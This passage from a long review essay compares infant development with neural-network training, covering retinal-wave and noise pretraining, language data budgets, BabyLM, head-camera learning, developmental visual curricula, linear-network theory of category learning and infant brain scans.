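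They then froze the weights and tested for three features of newborn visual systems:

- **Sensitivity to edges in early layers.** The networks received lines at ten orientations. In early layers, representations became less alike as the angle between the lines grew.
- **Sensitivity to shape in later layers.** The test objects combined four shapes with four colours. Untrained networks grouped them by colour, and trained ones grouped them by shape.
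- **Receptive fields that grow from layer to layer.** A receptive field is the part of the image that affects a unit. In trained networks, units in later layers drew on larger areas.

All three features became stronger as the number of frames rose from 10,000 to 160,000. Untrained networks had none of them. Networks trained on the same frames in scrambled order also had none, so the features depended on the images changing smoothly over time.

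The experiment shows that genes need not specify each edge detector if a general learner receives suitable waves. Pandey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system, because genes build the retina that makes the waves, and the simulator's settings came from real retinas. The researchers did not compare retinal waves with other smooth movies, such as drifting blobs or ordinary video, so the experiment doesn't show that retinal waves are special. The simulator, described in *Retinal Wave Behavior through Activity-Dependent Refractory Periods* (Godfrey and Swindale, 2007), starts waves at random points, whereas waves in living mice tend to start in one region.

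They also infer that brains and transformers learn in common ways. The evidence for this is weaker, because Albert's much simpler algorithm also found edges, and very different learners may find edges in any input that contains them. The preference for shape may be partly an artefact, since retinal waves carry no information about colour.

### How much of a head start

*Pre-training artificial neural networks with spontaneous retinal activity improves motion prediction* (May, Dauphin and Gjorgjieva, 2025) tested whether the waves made later learning easier, which Pandey and colleagues did not test. The networks received ten frames of a movie and had to predict the eleventh. Some trained first on simulated waves, and then all of them trained on a simulation of what a mouse sees as it runs down a corridor.

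Networks that had trained on waves predicted the corridor better before they had trained on it, and they stayed ahead early in that training. By the end, all the networks performed about equally. The early advantage also appeared with outdoor footage from a camera on a cat's head.

Extra practice doesn't explain the head start. When the researchers replaced the first pass through the corridor movie with a pass through the waves, so that every network received the same number of examples, the waves still gave a temporary lead. Shuffling the learned weights within each layer removed the advantage, so it depended on how the weights were arranged. The details of the waves mattered little. Moving squares worked about as well, waves without a directional bias worked almost as well, and blurred waves worked slightly better.

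Results on still images vary. *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) found that real and simulated waves helped mainly when a network had to recognise objects that had shifted position. *ReWaRD* reports that waves gave a gain similar to that of a state-of-the-art pretraining method.

Even random noise can help. Cheon, Lee and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with Random Noise for Fast and Robust Learning without Weight Transport*, trained networks on random pixels with random labels and drew new ones at every step, so there was nothing to learn about the world. They used feedback alignment, a variant of backpropagation that might be easier for a brain to carry out. The two methods compute the error signal *δ* for layer *l* as follows:

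Backpropagation: *δ*ₗ = (*W*ₗᵀ *δ*ₗ₊₁) ⊙ *φ*′(*o*ₗ)

Feedback alignment: *δ*ₗ = (*B*ₗ *δ*ₗ₊₁) ⊙ *φ*′(*o*ₗ)

Here *φ*′(*o*ₗ) measures how strongly each unit's output responds to a small change in its input, and ⊙ means multiplying unit by unit. Backpropagation sends errors back through the forward weights *W*, which a real neuron has no obvious way to access. Feedback alignment uses fixed random weights *B* instead. The errors become useful only as the forward weights come to resemble *B*, and this normally takes a lot of data. Training on noise made the forward weights more similar to *B* in advance. The table gives the percentage of images that two-layer networks then classified correctly.

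| Images | Feedback alignment alone | Noise first, then feedback alignment | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.3 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Clothing | 87.5 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 50.5 | 53.6 | 54.0 |
| Photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 20.2 | 24.5 | 24.6 |
| Photographs in 10 categories (STL-10) | 36.2 | 41.0 | 42.7 |

Training on noise closed most of the gap with backpropagation. The noise had to come before the real data, because noise afterward did not improve the match between *W* and *B*. But the noise mostly corrected a handicap that ordinary networks don't have. These small networks were also poor at classifying photographs by modern standards.

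Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, found that noise also helps networks trained with ordinary backpropagation, by improving their calibration. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2026 as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*. A well-calibrated network is right, for example, 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Networks with random starting weights often have high confidence before any learning. Pretraining with noise lowered that confidence to about chance level, and during later training, confidence and accuracy rose together. The networks were also less confident about kinds of images that were absent from their training. The improvement was largest in deeper networks with little training data, but the deepest had only six layers, and Cheon and Paik did not test language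 models.

The structure of the noise matters for some purposes. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Noise Pretraining for Implicit Neural Representations* concerns networks that each store an image or video. Training first on unstructured noise greatly improved how well they fit new images but prepared them poorly for removing noise from a picture. Noise with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural images worked well for both.

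### Kirchner and Byrnes on synthetic training data

Soon after Ge and colleagues' study appeared, Kirchner and Byrnes debated online how much the waves matter. Kirchner sees them as synthetic training data shaped by evolution. On this view, evolution pretrains the brain with tailor-made input and the environment then fine-tunes it, which might explain why people seem to need less computation to learn than AI systems do. Kirchner suspects that waves may even be better than real input at this stage, because they progress from coarse to detailed as the brain matures. Kirchner, who researches spontaneous activity, admitted to having an incentive to believe this.

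Byrnes replied that the waves carry too little information to resemble pretraining, and might speed up development by only a few days. Byrnes thinks evolution contributes more through the learning algorithm, the architecture and especially the reward function. Newborns lack language and conceptual reasoning and presumably develop them from real experience, whether or not infancy counts as pretraining.

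A rough calculation supports Byrnes's claim about how much information the waves carry. One wave a minute for two weeks makes about 20,000 waves. If each takes 1,000 bits to describe, which is probably generous, the total is 20 million bits per eye. A mouse brain has something like 10¹¹ synapses, so this is about 0.02% of the information needed to specify one bit per synapse.

A signal with little information can still change many connections, because the same learning rule applies at every synapse it reaches. Cheon's noise contained no information about the world, yet it raised accuracy by nearly five percentage points on one set of photographs. So even if waves supply little knowledge, as Byrnes argues, they could still prepare a brain to learn. Byrnes allowed that carefully timed synthetic data might help a network learn reliably.

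Byrnes also asked what retinal waves can do that ordinary sight can't. Kirchner cited a 2011 study in which spontaneous activity and responses to real images became more alike with age. Byrnes thought this suggested that real images would work equally well. Kirchner conceded that there was no direct evidence either way, because an experimenter would have to replace the waves with real input while the retina was still generating them.

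The closest test in artificial networks is May's comparison with equal training time. Training first on waves worked better than training first on real footage, as Kirchner expected, but the benefit was temporary, as Byrnes expected. Moving squares also worked, which is evidence against the idea that the input must be finely tailored, at least for these networks. Ge's mouse experiment is better evidence for tailoring, since the mice became less selective for direction when the waves lost their bias.

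Real input can also come too early in animals. *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex* reports that opening one eye early altered even cells that respond to the other eye. This fits Kirchner's view that the order of input matters, but it doesn't show that the brain learns anything better from waves. The extra activity may simply have upset the balance between excitation and inhibition before the brain could regulate it.

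None of these experiments varied the reward function, so they can't test Byrnes's whole ranking of what evolution provides. They do give some evidence that the learning algorithm matters, since switching from feedback alignment to backpropagation improved accuracy slightly more than noise did. Byrnes also doubted that synthetic early data could close much of the gap between AI and human abilities. Large models have since advanced enormously without a prenatal phase, which supports his view, but such a phase might still help them learn faster or judge their own confidence better.

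## The amount and order of what infants take in

Once a baby's eyes and ears work, most of its training data comes from the outside world. Children learn language from far less data than AI systems do, though how much less depends heavily on what one counts.

### Words heard and words read

All-day recordings of young American children suggest that a typical child hears about 12,000 words a day from adults. In the quietest tenth of homes the figure is below about 6,000, and in the most talkative tenth it is above about 21,000. At the typical rate, a child hears this many words in ten years:

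12,000 × 365 × 10 ≈ 44 million

Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many leading companies no longer publish their token counts, but Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or about 600,000 times as many as the child hears. The ratio is about 1.2 million for the quiet homes and 350,000 for the talkative ones. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026), a profile of the psychologist Chen Yu, gives a much lower ratio of 10,000 to 100,000. That would fit a model trained on roughly 0.4 to 4 trillion words, so the ratios probably differ because training sets have grown.

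Counting words leaves out everything a child sees. The computer scientist Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, so the child has taken in almost as much data, measured in bytes. But byte counts overstate how much information vision provides, because most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what it saw a moment earlier. Blind children also become fluent speakers, so sight can't explain how children learn language from far fewer words than Qwen3.

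Touch adds another stream of data that is harder to count. For *Making Sense of Touch from the Child's View for Contrastive Learning* (2026), annotators marked when touch occurred in children's head-camera video so that a network could learn from those moments. The count also leaves out what a child inherits through evolution. Comparing it with a language model's count is less fair still because the two learn different things, and a ten-year-old hasn't learned dozens of languages, contract law and programming. A fairer test is to train a language model on as many words as a child encounters and see what it learns.

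### Language models on a child's ration

In the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. The organisers supply a mixture of text that includes speech to children, film subtitles and children's books. One of the main tests uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

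In the 2024 round, the winning design, GPT-BERT, scored about 86% on the grammar test after training on 100 million words, and 81% after 10 million. Individual people score about 89%. On a test of basic knowledge about objects, space and social life, however, the larger version scored only about 58%, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained on about as many words as a child encounters therefore seems able to learn much of English grammar, but very little about the world the sentences describe.

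Children could get that knowledge by seeing and touching things. But when BabyLM let entrants add pictures to the text in 2024, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. Captioned photographs may be a poor substitute for a child's experience, or the methods for combining words and images may have worked poorly at this scale.

The comparison with children also favors the models, because some early entrants trained on the same text hundreds of times. A child hears an utterance once, though parents do repeat themselves. In 2024 the entries that used more computation tended to do better, and since 2025 the rules have allowed at most ten passes over the data. The competition shows that models can learn from far fewer words than companies use, partly through more computation on each word.

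### Learning from a child's camera

Other researchers train networks on what a child sees and hears together. Much of this work uses SAYCam, a set of recordings from cameras that three children wore on their heads. The cameras recorded for about two hours a week while the children were between six and 32 months old, according to *BabyVLM-V2* (2025).

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of one child's video in a 2024 study in *Science*. This was about 1% of the child's waking hours between six and 25 months. They paired roughly 37,500 transcribed utterances with frames from the same moments. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers and another did the same for each utterance. Training then made matching pairs more alike and mismatched pairs less alike, a method called contrastive learning. For frame *i*, the loss is

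−ln [exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ)]

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the scaled similarity between frame *i* and utterance *j*. Suppose a frame shows a ball. Its similarity is 2 to the utterance spoken at the time, and 1 and 0 to two others. The network gives the right utterance a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. Nobody tells the network which object a word names. It has to work that out from many occasions on which a word and an object occur together.

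In the test, the network received a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's video, and had to pick the frame that showed the object. It was right 62% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67%. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the pairing of frames and utterances before training, the network's score fell to 27%, so it was using the link between what the child saw and what the child heard. On clean pictures of unfamiliar examples, the network scored 35%.

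Sixty-one hours are therefore enough for a fairly general learner to attach some common nouns to familiar scenes. Toddlers can do more with a word, as the last score suggests. The network also had the advantage of receiving speech already divided into written words. In 2025 Vong and Brenden Lake removed part of this advantage by using automatic transcripts of more than 500 hours from all three children, and the networks again learned which words went with which objects.

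Networks can learn a good deal from video without any words. Emin Orhan and Lake trained networks on 200 hours of video from a single child, and reported in 2024 that the best reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In the same year, the BabyView project used 493 hours from more children and found that performance rose with the amount of video but stayed below that of networks trained on curated images. Video from a child's view contains many blurred frames and shots of walls, which curated sets leave out.

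Recent work tries to extract more from the same footage. *BabyVLM-V2* uses video and conversations as well as single images, and its model answers in words, whereas the earlier version only scored options. *Objects Before Words* (2026) builds in a tendency to find objects before matching language to them. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) addresses continual learning, which children must also do. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) aims for physical understanding, such as judging depth and motion, rather than naming things. These projects differ in how much structure they give the learner, so their successes would not all support the same theory of development.

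### Newborn chicks and networks in the same world

A child and a network nearly always receive different inputs, which might explain any difference in what they learn. Experiments with newborn chicks mostly avoid this problem. Chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent, so an experimenter can control everything they see.

The psychologist Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with two display walls. In the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, Wood showed this object on one wall and an unfamiliar one on the other, and counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time near the object it knew. The chicks recognised the object from 11 new ranges of viewpoint, even when the new view differed more from the old one, pixel by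 pixel, than the unfamiliar object did.

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), Pandey, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine. A simulated agent walked around and turned its head, collecting 10,000 images in each of four versions of the chamber. The researchers trained networks on these images alone, starting from random weights and using no labels, then froze the weights.

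The networks also learned to recognise the object from new viewpoints. Those trained to treat images close together in time as related also tended to succeed and fail on the same viewpoints as the chicks. At ten images a second, 10,000 images would make about 17 minutes of film. Networks are normally trained on such a set many times over, but these didn't need more raw footage than a chick gets in a week.

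This weakens a common argument for innate knowledge of objects, that a newborn's experience is too poor to explain what it can do. A single slowly turning object gives a moving animal many useful views. The chick might still have innate knowledge, but its success in this task is no longer good evidence of it.

The match between animal and network isn't complete. The agent didn't follow the path of any real chick, and it never saw its own wings or feet. In the tests, a chick walked towards one of the walls, whereas the network gave no such response. It had learned useful features on its own, but the researchers had to train a simple classifier, with labels, to read the answer from the frozen network.

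Wood's group also manipulated the input itself. Chicks raised with a smoothly moving object came to recognise it from new views, but chicks raised with an object that changed abruptly did not. Transformers trained on retinal waves in scrambled order likewise failed to develop their usual features. The same manipulation had a similar effect in both, which is the strongest kind of evidence for an analogy. The result would be more impressive if the networks had learned to rely on smoothness, but their training rule already treats neighbouring frames as belonging together, so scrambling the frames was bound to disrupt learning.

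### How infants filter their own input

Human infants see less detail than adults do. At three months their contrast sensitivity, the ability to tell slightly different shades apart, is about 50 times lower than an adult's, according to *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr, 2023). Colour vision is also poor at first, but by four to six months infants sort hues much as adults do. Their visual sharpness comes close to the adult level between six and 12 months and keeps improving until about three years.

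What an infant sees also depends on its body. The developmental psychologist Linda Smith and her colleagues used head cameras to show that faces fill much of a young baby's view, and that hands and the objects in them become more common by the second year. Sitting, crawling and walking each bring different things into sight. A toddler holds a toy close to its face, so the toy looks large and central and hides most of the clutter. In experiments by Smith and Yu, toddlers were more likely to learn a toy's name if they heard it while the toy was large and central in their view.

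Oppenheimer reports that Yu noticed how much adults miss after he fitted cameras to his own children. The recordings showed that the children often couldn't see what he was pointing at. In a later study of families reading picture books, a child's own pointing did more than a parent's to organise attention and clarify what a word meant. Parents often follow the child's attention. *Parent Speech in Free Play Is Guided by Infant Attention* found that exchanges about toys were more likely to begin with the infant's gaze than with the parent's speech, although its researchers had predicted the opposite.

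These choices produce good training data for machines. Yu and colleagues recorded toddlers and parents with head cameras, and networks trained on the toddlers' views recognised objects better than those trained on the parents' views. Ayzenberg and Behrmann's review *Development of visual object recognition* calls this "self-curation". The networks in Yu's study benefited from it but did none themselves, since a child had already decided where to look and what to pick up. Curiosity also influences such decisions.

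### Eye contact and speech

Babies overhear a lot of speech that isn't meant for them, and eye contact may help them choose what to learn. *Eye contact may act as a learning "switch" for babies' brains* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2003 experiment in which nine-month-olds learned foreign speech sounds from a person in the room but not from the same lessons on video.

Victoria Leong and colleagues studied the role of gaze more directly in a 2026 paper in *Nature Communications*, with infants in Britain and Singapore. Whether the infants learned words depended on whether the speaker looked directly at them. Kaili Clackson, one of the researchers, says in the University of Cambridge's *Eye contact helps infants tune in to speakers' brainwaves and learn language* that without eye contact "nothing was going in", even when an infant seemed to be watching the screen attentively. The researchers also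 measured neural coupling, which is how well the adult's brain activity predicts the infant's later activity. Coupling was stronger with direct gaze, and they think it helps explain why the infants learned.

The effect on learning is easier to accept than this explanation. An infant who is following the speech closely would probably show both more coupling and more learning, even if coupling had no effect on learning. In *Enhanced word learning and neural synchrony during children's storytelling*, children and an instructor made eye contact for about 40% of the time, but neither eye contact nor synchrony between their brains correlated with how much the children learned. Those sessions were live storytelling, so the result doesn't contradict Leong's, but it makes a general rule less likely. Children can also learn words from conversations between other people, according to earlier studies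 reviewed in *The Feasibility of Remote Visual-World Eye-Tracking With Young Children*, so eye contact seems to be useful but not always necessary.

AI developers also have to decide which language is worth learning from, and they usually do this by filtering text before training. Vong's network had no cue for which utterances were worth learning from, and it learned from every transcribed one in the same way, including remarks about things outside the camera's view.

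### Training networks on blurred and ordered images

If an infant's blurry early vision is useful, and not just a side effect of immature eyes, a neural network should benefit from a similar start. Jinsi and colleagues tested this by training networks on photographs from more than 500 everyday categories, such as dogs and trucks. Some networks received sharp images throughout, while others started with heavily blurred images that became fully sharp over the first 50 passes through the data.

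The networks that started with blurry images classified the everyday categories better, and they kept an advantage when they later learned finer ones. Blur removes surface detail, so the network has to rely on overall shape, which tends to be similar within a category. But the advantage appeared only with grey images, perhaps because colour gave the networks another way to classify images without learning shapes.

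Earlier results that Jinsi and colleagues review were also mixed. In one experiment, starting training with blurred images helped networks recognise blurred images, but only if later training still included some. In another, it made networks less sensitive to blur when recognising faces, but not when recognising objects.

The most thorough test so far is in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), which combined decades of measurements of human vision, from birth to age 25, into a filter that changes with age. In the main version, each pass through the training images stood for two months of life. As the network "aged", images became sharper and more colourful, and fainter patterns of light and dark became visible.

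Lu and colleagues then showed the networks images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It is about 0.96 for adults and 0.34 for a network that Lu and colleagues trained in the ordinary way on 1.5 million images. The setting that most favoured shape raised it to 0.90. A milder setting reached 0.70 and improved ordinary accuracy from 63% to 65%. A setting in between reached 0.83 but lost about four percentage points of accuracy.

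Lu and colleagues also let different parts of vision develop separately. Each figure in the table comes from a single trained network.

| What developed during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast mattered far more here than blur, which had little effect even though most earlier studies had focused on it. A strict contrast threshold removes faint texture and leaves the strong outlines of objects, so it does directly what researchers had hoped blur would do.

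To check whether the filters alone had produced this result, Lu and colleagues presented the same settings in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, the networks trained in the natural order had a markedly higher shape bias than those trained in random order, so the order contributed. Filtering probably contributed too. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that removing fine detail makes vision models behave more like people.

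This benefit hardly changed when Lu and colleagues increased the training set from 280,000 images to 1.5 million, although on Sutton's view a benefit borrowed from development should shrink as data grows. On a test of shapes hidden in scenes, their best network found 36% of the shapes, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much larger general model. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now old, and 1.5 million images is a small training set, so the benefit could still fade at the scale of current systems. The gains are also mainly in robustness and resemblance to people, and accuracy on clean photographs improves by two points at most.

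Other studies have also found improvements in robustness. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) gradually reduces blur during training. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* combines blur, grey images and smooth video. Its best schedule followed these with ordinary training and beat ordinary training alone, including on video from infants' head cameras. The schedule can also affect a network's internal organisation. According to MIT's *Study: Babies' poor vision may help organize visual brain pathways*, networks trained on coarse grey images before sharp coloured ones developed a distinct group of units that respond to coarse, colourless input. These units resemble one of the main pathways in the human visual system.

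Real infant video has a natural order, even without added blur. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* describes how an infant's view changes slowly at first, then fills with objects and action as the infant begins to reach and move. When networks were trained on infant video in natural, reversed or disrupted order, those that began with video from the youngest infants did best, apparently because it was slow and simple.

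Starting language models on easier text has helped less than starting image networks on blurred images. Many entrants in the 2023 BabyLM challenge tried it in imitation of childhood, and most gained little or nothing. This is possibly because blur hides surface detail that an image network would otherwise rely on, while short sentences don't force a language model to learn anything it would have missed.

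*Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks* (Mohapatra, 2026) models infant perception and reports no training benefit. Filters again imitate the senses at each age, and a small network learns to make predictions from the filtered input over a simulated first year. At the newborn stage, Mohapatra could not recover a toy's position from the network's activity at all. A network trained directly on the same filtered images captured 57% of the variation in position, so the blurred images contained information that the newborn-stage network had not yet learned to extract. In hearing, by contrast, the networks extracted about as much as their input allowed. If infants are similar, poor eyesight explains only part of what newborns fail to see.

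## How repeated input becomes categories

An infant who repeatedly sees cats, birds and trees comes to group them. Children tend to learn broad distinctions, such as animal or plant, before fine ones, such as robin or canary. Their knowledge often changes little for long periods, then reorganises suddenly. Between these reorganisations, some children hold false beliefs that they can't have picked up from experience, such as that worms have bones.

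*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) shows all three patterns in a very simple artificial network and explains mathematically where they come from.

### How a network learns one distinction

The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to predict its properties, such as flying. It has two layers of weights and is linear, so its units only multiply and add.

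Suppose the training data cover a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The animals can move, the plants have roots, and each organism has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks a table of these organisms and their properties into separate distinctions and gives each a strength, *s*. The animal–plant distinction has a strength of about 1.7 and the bird–fish distinction 1. The broad distinction is stronger because it accounts for more of the table.

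To learn a distinction, the network has to pass it through both layers. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the weights that carry it in the first and second layers. The network has then learned the distinction to the extent *a* = *w*₁*w*₂, and learning is complete when *a* = *s*. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the other weight:

*τ* d*w*₁/d*t* = *w*₂(*s* − *a*)

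*τ* d*w*₂/d*t* = *w*₁(*s* − *a*)

Here *t* is time, counted in passes through the data, and *τ* is a constant that is larger when the learning rate is smaller. If both weights start out small and equal, each is √*a*, and combining the two equations gives

d*a*/d*t* = (2/*τ*) *a*(*s* − *a*)

Learning is slow at first because *a* is small. It is fastest when *a* is half of *s*, and it slows again as the error disappears. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

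*a*(*t*) = *sE* / (*E* − 1 + *s*/*a*₀), where *E* = exp(2*st*/*τ*)

and *a*₀ is the starting value of *a*. Take a strong distinction with *s* = 4 and a weak one with *s* = 1, both starting from 0.01. The strong one is 90% complete after about 1.0*τ*, when the weak one has reached only 7%. The weak one needs about 3.4*τ*.

A network with a single layer learns differently. Its rate of learning depends only on the remaining error, so both distinctions progress together.

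| Time to reach 90% | Strong distinction (*s* = 4) | Weak distinction (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 1.0*τ* | 3.4*τ* |
| One layer | 2.3*τ* | 2.3*τ* |

The sudden steps and the clear order therefore come from having two weights in series. Growth also depends on how much the network has already learned, so a small head start can matter a lot, for instance when two input pathways compete.

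The same equation explains the false beliefs. Once the network has learned to separate animals from plants, but not yet birds from fish, its output for a salmon is that of an average animal. In the example, its prediction that salmon can fly rises towards 0.5, then falls to zero as it learns to separate birds from fish. Single-layer networks never make this kind of temporary mistake.

People don't always learn broad distinctions first. For example, they learn the name "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues point out that naming tasks usually involve older children, who may have learned to tell animals from plants long before. But even in laboratory experiments that control how often each item appears, people often learn middle-level categories first. The theory can accommodate this because it predicts that people learn the strongest distinction first, whether or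 not it is the broadest. Middle-level distinctions are the strongest if categories at that level differ sharply from one another. To test this prediction in a child, researchers would need to measure how strong each distinction is in the child's experience.

### What a linear network leaves out

A linear network can't learn a property that depends on a combination of others, such as a rule that a berry is edible if it is red or soft but not both. It also can't use context to decide whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. This model learns each distinction independently, whereas in a more complex network, learning one distinction can change how the network represents another.

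The derivation also assumes that learning is gradual, that the weights start small, and that the inputs for different items don't resemble each other. A robin would then look no more like a canary than like an oak, which isn't true for an infant. Still, the order of learning doesn't depend on the network being linear, since an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network went through much the same stages. It separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items.

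### Whether language models learn in the same order

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) extended the theory to models that predict the next word in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*. They measured the strength of each distinction from a table of which words can follow which contexts, and again the model learns the strongest distinctions first. Their argument about timing assumes that the representation of each context can vary freely and that training uses squared error, so it doesn't directly cover a full transformer.

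Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained a transformer on an invented language with a known hierarchy of word categories. The language has four broad categories, which always appear in the same order. Three of them split into halves, and a word from one half can only go with words from the matching half of the next category. Two of those three split again into quarters under a similar rule. The transformer separated the broad categories by step 24,000 of training, the halves by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000.

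The linear theory predicts this order, but children may learn grammar in the opposite order. Some developmental studies cited in the same paper suggest that a child first learns to use a particular verb, such as "kick", and only later forms a general pattern for verbs of that type.

Models trained on real text show clear jumps, but the order is less tidy. Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked when 35 categories of words became readable from the weights that turn a model's internal activity into predictions. In a model with 160 million weights, all 35 became readable almost at once, between steps 128 and 1,000, within the first 1% of training. A model with a billion weights gave a similar result. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*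 (2026) also describes an S-shaped course, in which the representations of words change little at first, then move quickly towards their final state and settle. Models become competent with word forms before they become competent with meaning.

Other research has found that skills emerge in an order that is consistent across models. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) followed four families of models with 410 million to 13 billion weights and found that simpler skills tended to appear before the skills built from them. The researchers also used a model's representations to predict how it would progress on simple combined tasks they had not yet tested, and these predictions accounted for 68–84% of the variation. This method is useful for forecasting AI training, but it does not draw on observations of children.

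Two results fit the theory less well. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) sampled 100 features at each of several training stages of an English and Japanese model. Features tied to particular tokens became more common before features for broader concepts did, which is closer to fine before broad than to the broad-before-fine order the theory predicts. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly Pythia's training loss depended on the part of its representation that held each of 12 concepts. For some concepts this dependence stayed high or returned several times during training, whereas in the linear theory the network learns each distinction once.

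Sudden steps therefore seem common in language models, while broad-to-fine learning is clearest when the data have a neat hierarchy. The bilingual model could still fit the theory if it learned its strongest patterns first, since the words that follow a particular token may be easier to predict than anything about a concept shared by two languages. But this explanation comes after the result, and it would be more convincing if someone measured the strength of the patterns in the training text and predicted in advance the order in which the model would learn them.

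### Categories in the brains of two-month-olds

Even if children and networks learn in a similar order, they may represent what they learn differently. Comparing the representations requires recordings of infants' brain activity, which are hard to get because babies move. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 awake two-month-olds and 65 nine-month-olds. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. After discarding scans with too much movement, they compared data from 101 of the younger infants and 44 of the older ones with data from 17 adults.

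The infants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, crabs, trees, towels and supermarket shelves. Each picture grew larger on the screen to hold their attention. The researchers left out faces, because people probably have specialised mechanisms for those.

For each of the 630 pairs of pictures, the researchers calculated how similar the patterns of brain activity were. This gave them a table of similarities, and they could make the same kind of table for adults or for an artificial network. Correlating two tables shows whether the pairs of pictures that produce similar activity in one system also do so in the other, even if no unit in the network corresponds to any neuron.

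At two months, the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, already distinguished the categories. Differences in the pictures' size, elongation, colour and compactness did not explain this. The region also separated animate things from inanimate ones and, more weakly, large objects from small ones.

| Correlation | Two months | Nine months | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral activity with the animate–inanimate distinction | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
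| Ventral activity with the large–small distinction | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Primary visual cortex with the same area in adults | 0.79 | 0.81 | – |
| Lateral occipital cortex with the same area in adults | 0.12 | 0.30 | – |

A rubber duck grouped with the real animals at every age, so what the researchers call animacy may partly be resemblance to an animal.

The lateral occipital cortex, on the side of the brain, matured much later. In adults this area responds to objects, but in infants it showed no sign of the categories. The signal there was about as clean as in early visual areas, so poor scan quality doesn't explain the difference. Researchers usually place this area before the ventral cortex in visual processing, so the later stage seems to develop first. Ratan Murty, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told Georgia Tech that brain maturation is therefore "non-hierarchical".

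The scans don't show broad distinctions appearing before fine ones. At two months, the division between animate and inanimate things was about as clear as the individual categories, though it became much clearer by nine months. The broad distinction may have come first at a younger age, or infants' first categories may arise in some other way. Categories also appear later in infants' behaviour than in their brains. Infants' looking doesn't reveal the division into animals, small objects and large objects until about ten months. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants’ brains* puts the age at which looking distinguishes faces from objects at four to ten months.

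### How well networks match infants

O'Doherty and colleagues then compared the scans with AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. They used one version with random weights and others fully trained on photographs. The trained networks matched the brain better at every age. Networks trained with and without labels matched the infants' scans similarly well.

The useful features can therefore be learned from images, but this doesn't show that the infants learned them that way. A two-month-old has had little visual experience, most of it blurred. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether infants learn the categories very quickly or have some of this structure from birth.

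In an earlier conference paper, *Models trained on infant views are more predictive of infant visual cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network's own experience mattered. They compared CLIP, which learned from internet images, with Vong's network, which learned from head-camera video. Vong's network better predicted activity in the ventral cortex of infants, while CLIP was the better predictor for adults.

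CLIP had more than 600 times as many images, so the amount of data could explain the result just as well as the baby's view of the world. The child with the camera was also at least six months old, and saw the world more sharply and from different positions than a two-month-old does. A useful control would be a network trained on a random 600,000 of CLIP's images. If it matched the infants as well as the network trained on the child's video did, the child's viewpoint would not be the reason for the match.

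### Speech in children's brains and in AI models

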